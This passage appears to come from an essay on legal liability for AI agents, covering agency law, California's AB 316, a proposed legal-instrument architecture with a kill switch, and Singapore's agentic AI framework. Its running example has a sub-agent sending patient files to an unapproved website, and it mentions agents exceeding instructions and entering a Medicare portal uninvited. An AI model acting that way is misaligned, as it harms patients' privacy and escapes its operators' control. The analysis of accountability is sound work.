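A more damaging objection is that a company could reduce its liability by giving its AI agent more freedom, because under agency law a principal's liability for a legal agent's torts depends on how much the principal controls the agent. HHS's agency test already gives hospitals an incentive to supervise their vendors less, and a careless analogy between AI agents and legal agents would extend that incentive to everyone who runs an AI agent.

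Kolt would allocate liability according to who could have prevented the harm and who has the resources to repair it. A court would look at who had seen the safety tests and who could change the design. In the running example, the vendor would be mainly responsible because it could have closed off the open web. The hospital would bear some responsibility if its contract allowed any tool. The Restatement supports this approach, since it makes a principal liable for negligence in selecting, training or supervising a legal agent. A similar duty for AI agents would fall on people and companies, so it wouldn't matter that the software hadn't agreed to anything.

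Under agency law, an agent with special skills must meet a higher standard of care, which suggests expecting more of an AI agent built for hospital records than of a general office assistant. Kolt warns that large developers might then avoid building specialised products and leave the work to smaller companies whose products are less reliable.

Desai and Riedl rely more on engineering. Software usually uses an online service through an interface designed by the service's owner, and the interface can refuse requests that the owner does not allow. They argue that this may restrain an AI agent more firmly than the law restrains a person. This works for the hospital's record system. But an interface mainly protects the organisation that runs it, and the conversion website's interface was built to accept files from anyone.

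Of the three questions, agency law helps most with onward delegation, where the subagent rule sets a condition for passing work on and identifies who is responsible for it. It also offers a test for whether an act was authorised. It is a poor guide on control unless lawmakers also adopt something like Kolt's criterion.

### Barring the defence that the AI acted on its own

California has taken a narrower approach with AB 316 (section 1714.46 of the California Civil Code). Since 1 January 2026, a defendant who "developed, modified, or used" artificial intelligence may not argue in its defense that the AI "autonomously caused the harm". The law defines artificial intelligence broadly enough to cover any AI agent, and it would apply to the model provider, the vendor and the hospital.

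The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 316 (Krell)* (2025), an analysis of the bill, acknowledges that no defendant was known to have won with this defence. Its example of an attempt is a Canadian case in which Air Canada's chatbot had wrongly told a passenger that he could claim a bereavement discount after his flight. The airline argued that the chatbot was "a separate legal entity that is responsible for its own actions", but a tribunal in British Columbia rejected the argument and ordered the airline to pay $812.02.

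It makes sense to close off a bad argument before companies litigate it for years. The law firm Baker Botts describes the prohibition as narrow but targeted. The bill's supporters also stressed that it changed little, since a plaintiff must still prove every element of the claim.

Business groups feared that courts would read the bill as excluding any evidence about how an AI system behaved. Amendments on 2 September 2025 clarified which defences and evidence remained available (California Legislature, 2025). The final text lets defendants present other defences, including evidence on causation and foreseeability, and evidence that someone else was at fault.

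Suppose a patient in California sues the vendor for negligence after the upload. The vendor can't argue that the sub-agent chose the website by itself, but it can still argue that nobody could have foreseen the choice, which is nearly the same argument. If a court accepts it whenever a model does something surprising, the statute will have changed only how vendors word their defence.

Much therefore depends on how precisely the vendor had to foresee the harm. Blycha, Myint and colleagues argue in *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) that the law generally requires only that a company could foresee the kind of harm, not the exact way it came about. They add that published incidents have put companies on notice that AI agents exceed their instructions. On this view, the vendor had to foresee that an AI agent with patient files and access to the open web might send the files somewhere it shouldn't,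 but didn't have to predict that particular website. Kolt doubts whether a foreseeability requirement suits software that behaves so unpredictably.

The fault provision may be more useful to plaintiffs than it first appears. A defendant may point to the fault of "any other person or entity", so a jury might assign 60% to the vendor, 25% to the hospital and 15% to the model provider. The vendor might argue that the AI agent is also an "entity" and should bear a share. A court should reject that reading because it would restore the excuse the legislature had just removed.

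No published ruling appears to have applied the section in its first eleven months. Recent lawsuits suggest that its effect may be modest. In *Craddock v. OpenAI*, filed in a federal court in California in July 2026, a business owner alleges that ChatGPT wrote inadequate confidentiality agreements, which she sent to manufacturers. Daily Journal's *Business owner sues OpenAI over ChatGPT's allegedly faulty legal guidance* (2026) reports her claim that the guidance led her to overestimate her legal protection. Even if the section applies, OpenAI could dispute whether the guidance caused her any loss.

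The State of California sued OpenAI on 16 November, after several alleged cyberattacks involving the company's AI agents and models. According to Blycha and colleagues, the state alleges that OpenAI knowingly developed and tested highly capable models without adequate safeguards and monitoring. The complaint is about decisions people made, so it would hardly matter if OpenAI could still blame the software.

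California's AB 316 prevents companies from blaming the software, but it doesn't create a new claim or determine which company is responsible for a breach. It also doesn't address control or onward delegation. Law360's *Senate Panel Seeks To Hold AI Giants Liable For Rogue Hacks* reports that some US senators from both parties want to go further and impose civil and criminal liability on the makers and users of advanced AI models for misuse of those models.

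### A legal instrument that software can check

A court decides who was responsible long after the files have been disclosed. The Autonomy Under Law Architecture, which Blycha and colleagues proposed in November 2026, would build legal limits into the system that runs the AI agent and check each act against them before the agent carries it out.

An access token can't establish who bears legal responsibility for an AI agent or whether the person who granted the agent's authority had the right to grant it. Blycha and colleagues start from this problem, which they call the "legal attribution gap".

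Under their proposal, organisations would register AI systems and datasets, and the registry would tie each to at least one identified person or company. A "smart legal instrument", a legal document with terms that a computer can evaluate, would govern each registered item and be cryptographically bound to it. The instrument could include a clause that applies the relevant legislation and court decisions as they stand at the time of each act. The design also includes a way to withdraw an AI agent's authority, which the paper calls a legal kill switch.

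For the archive job, the vendor's instrument might name the hospital as the source of the authority and allow transfers to four approved file converters. If format-agent tried to reach a different website, the system would block the attempt and record it. A gateway could block it too, but the instrument would also show who had authorised what. The idea is appealing because the system enforces the limit as fast as the software acts, and investigators have a named company to start with after an incident.

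A computer can easily check whether a recipient is on a list, but applying a legal term such as HIPAA's "minimum necessary" to a transfer takes judgment. The design provides for both fixed clauses and "semantic evaluation", an assessment of what words mean. If a language model does that assessment, it may make the same kind of mistake as the AI agent it supervises.

The larger objection is that the architecture is still mostly a design. The paper describes its components, how they fit together and how companies and governments might use them. The open questions it lists include the protocol specification, a formal specification and threat model, the basis in legislation, and empirical validation. Without a threat model, which sets out what attackers might try, nobody can yet judge how well the system would resist them. Ibrahim and Li's scheme for tracking delegations is much less ambitious,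 but they proved properties of it and measured its speed.

The architecture also depends on people joining it. Blycha and colleagues want organisations to admit only registered AI agents. A hospital could require this of its vendor, but the rules on information blocking and the case for a right to delegate would make it harder to turn away a patient whose own AI agent was unregistered. A register also wouldn't have stopped the AI agent that entered the Medicare portal without requesting admission.

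If it worked, the architecture would help more with control and onward delegation than the other proposals would, because it could enforce limits while the AI agent was running. It would also supply evidence for attributing breaches. The paper accepts that some liability under ordinary common law would remain, so a court might still find others at fault besides the registered company.

### Singapore's division of responsibility

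In January 2026, Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority, a government agency, published a voluntary Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI. Under the framework, the organisation that deploys an AI agent and the people who oversee the agent are accountable for what it does. The organisation should agree with model developers and other suppliers on who does what, including in its contracts. Users share some responsibility, so the organisation should tell them what the agent can do and train those who work with it.

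In the archive job, the framework would have the hospital and the vendor agree beforehand on who decides which outside services the software may use. The clerk would need to know that the AI agent could send files elsewhere, but she could hardly be held responsible for a website she had never seen. The framework is therefore most helpful on questions of control, and it encourages companies to discuss onward delegation early. It doesn't determine who pays after a leak. If the hospital and the vendor had each assumed that the other was checking the list of tools, they would still need a contract, a regulator or a court to settle which of them was liable.
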